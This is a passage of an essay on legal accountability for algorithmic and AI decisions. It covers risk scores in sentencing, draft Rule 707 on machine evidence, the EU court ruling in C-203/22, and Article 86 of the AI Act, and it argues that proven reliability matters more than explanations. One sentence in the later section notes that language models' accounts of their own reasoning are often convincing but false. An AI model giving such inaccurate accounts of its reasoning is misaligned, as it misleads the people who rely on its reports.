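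Errors are also hard to discover. Nobody can tell whether a man in prison would have committed another crime if the judge had released him, so nobody may ever learn that his risk score was wrong. Only a study of many people who were released could show how often a "high risk" score is mistaken.

### Machine evidence without an expert

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the side that calls an expert to show the judge that the opinion probably rests on enough facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid this requirement by presenting a program's output without an expert. For example, a program could compare two songs and report that one copies the other.

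In August 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a draft Rule 707 that would prevent this by holding a machine's output to the standard of Rule 702 whenever that rule would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, which presumably include thermometers. Public comment closed in February 2026. Even if the draft is approved at every later stage, it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

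The draft would make the party that wants to use the evidence answer for it. If that party couldn't show that the program was reliable, the jury wouldn't see the output. Unlike a fine or damages, this would prevent a badly supported claim from being used at all. Of these rules, it's also the closest to computational reliabilism, since the party could rely on tests and a record of success without explaining every step.

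But the rule would share that theory's difficulty in deciding which past cases count. A program that compares pop songs well may do badly with folk music, and a company that sells it has an incentive to present the more flattering figures. The other side may need access to the program and its own expert to find the weaknesses, and a poor defendant may have neither. The rule may also make lawyers more willing to offer machine evidence without an expert, since it would set out how to do so.

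### What a European company has to explain

A phone company refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile contract to a person known in court papers only as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that CK might not be able to pay. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and CK asked for it.

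In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

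A company might tell a customer that it would have accepted her if her income had been 200 euros higher. It can find this out by running the program again with a different income, even if no one understands how the program works. Unlike many explanations of opaque systems, this statement can also be tested. But several different changes may each have reversed the decision, such as a longer stay at the same address, and the company could mention only the one that sounds most reasonable.

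The court was less willing than Wisconsin's to treat secrecy as decisive. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. That body, rather than the company, decides how much the customer can see, and it may still withhold some of the information.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a related right. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and that an organization makes using certain high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring, education or credit. People who think such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection rule, this right also applies when a person made the final decision.

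Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and was originally to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest, which could delay when people can make full use of Article 86.

### Explanations or proven reliability

The rules differ most in what they require people to show.

| Rule | Who must answer | What they must show | What happens if they fail |
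|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE authorship | Every named author | Little in advance, but they must see that questions get resolved | Correction or retraction |
| STOC 2027 | Human authors | That one of them can explain the work | Rejection or withdrawal |
| US court filings | The lawyer who signs | That she made a reasonable inquiry | Fines or removal from the case |
| *Moffatt* | The company | Reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy | Damages |
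| *Loomis* | The sentencing judge | Reasons for the sentence besides the score | A possible appeal |
| Draft Rule 707 | The party using the evidence | Reliable methods, reliably applied | The judge excludes the evidence |
| C-203/22 | The company behind the automated decision | How it used the person's data | The person can enforce her right to an explanation |

The case for demanding explanations is strongest when the person affected has information that the system lacks. Suppose a lender confuses 50 of its 10,000 applicants with other people of the same name, and its program refuses all 50 because of debts they never had. These errors lower the program's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so an audit could easily miss them. But each of the 50 would recognize the mistake at once if the lender told them which debt had counted against them, though they couldn't detect it from the program's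 success rate, however high.

Giving someone an explanation also treats them as a person who can argue back. This matters more for a prison sentence than for a phone contract, so it is unfortunate that Loomis learned less about his score than the EU court's ruling would have entitled CK to learn.

However, people can also explain a bad rule. A lender that refuses everyone under 25 can state its reason in one sentence that the customer will understand, but that doesn't show that people under 25 fail to repay their loans. To find that out, someone has to compare the lender's predictions with what borrowers did. Individual explanations are also a poor way to discover that a program makes more mistakes about one group than another, because each customer sees only her own case. And an explanation can be convincing but false, as language models' accounts of their own reasoning often are.

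Requiring proof of reliability avoids these problems and doesn't penalize a system for being hard to understand. But the proof is only as good as the cases it covers, and some fields have no known right answers to test against. A company can also show that its system is reliable on average and still do nothing about an individual customer's complaint.

It therefore seems best to require evidence that a system is reliable before anyone uses it for important decisions, and to add a right to an explanation where the person affected could use it to find an error or contest the reasons. If Ruth's hospital were in the EU, her patient might not have a right to an explanation under either European rule. A program that reads scans is normally a medical device, which Article 86 doesn't cover. Ruth also made the final decision herself, so it probably wasn't fully automated like the one in CK's case.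 The program's maker does have to provide clinical evidence that it works. That is probably the more important protection for the patient, since he couldn't have corrected the reading of the scan himself, but he would have to rely on his doctors to explain what went wrong.
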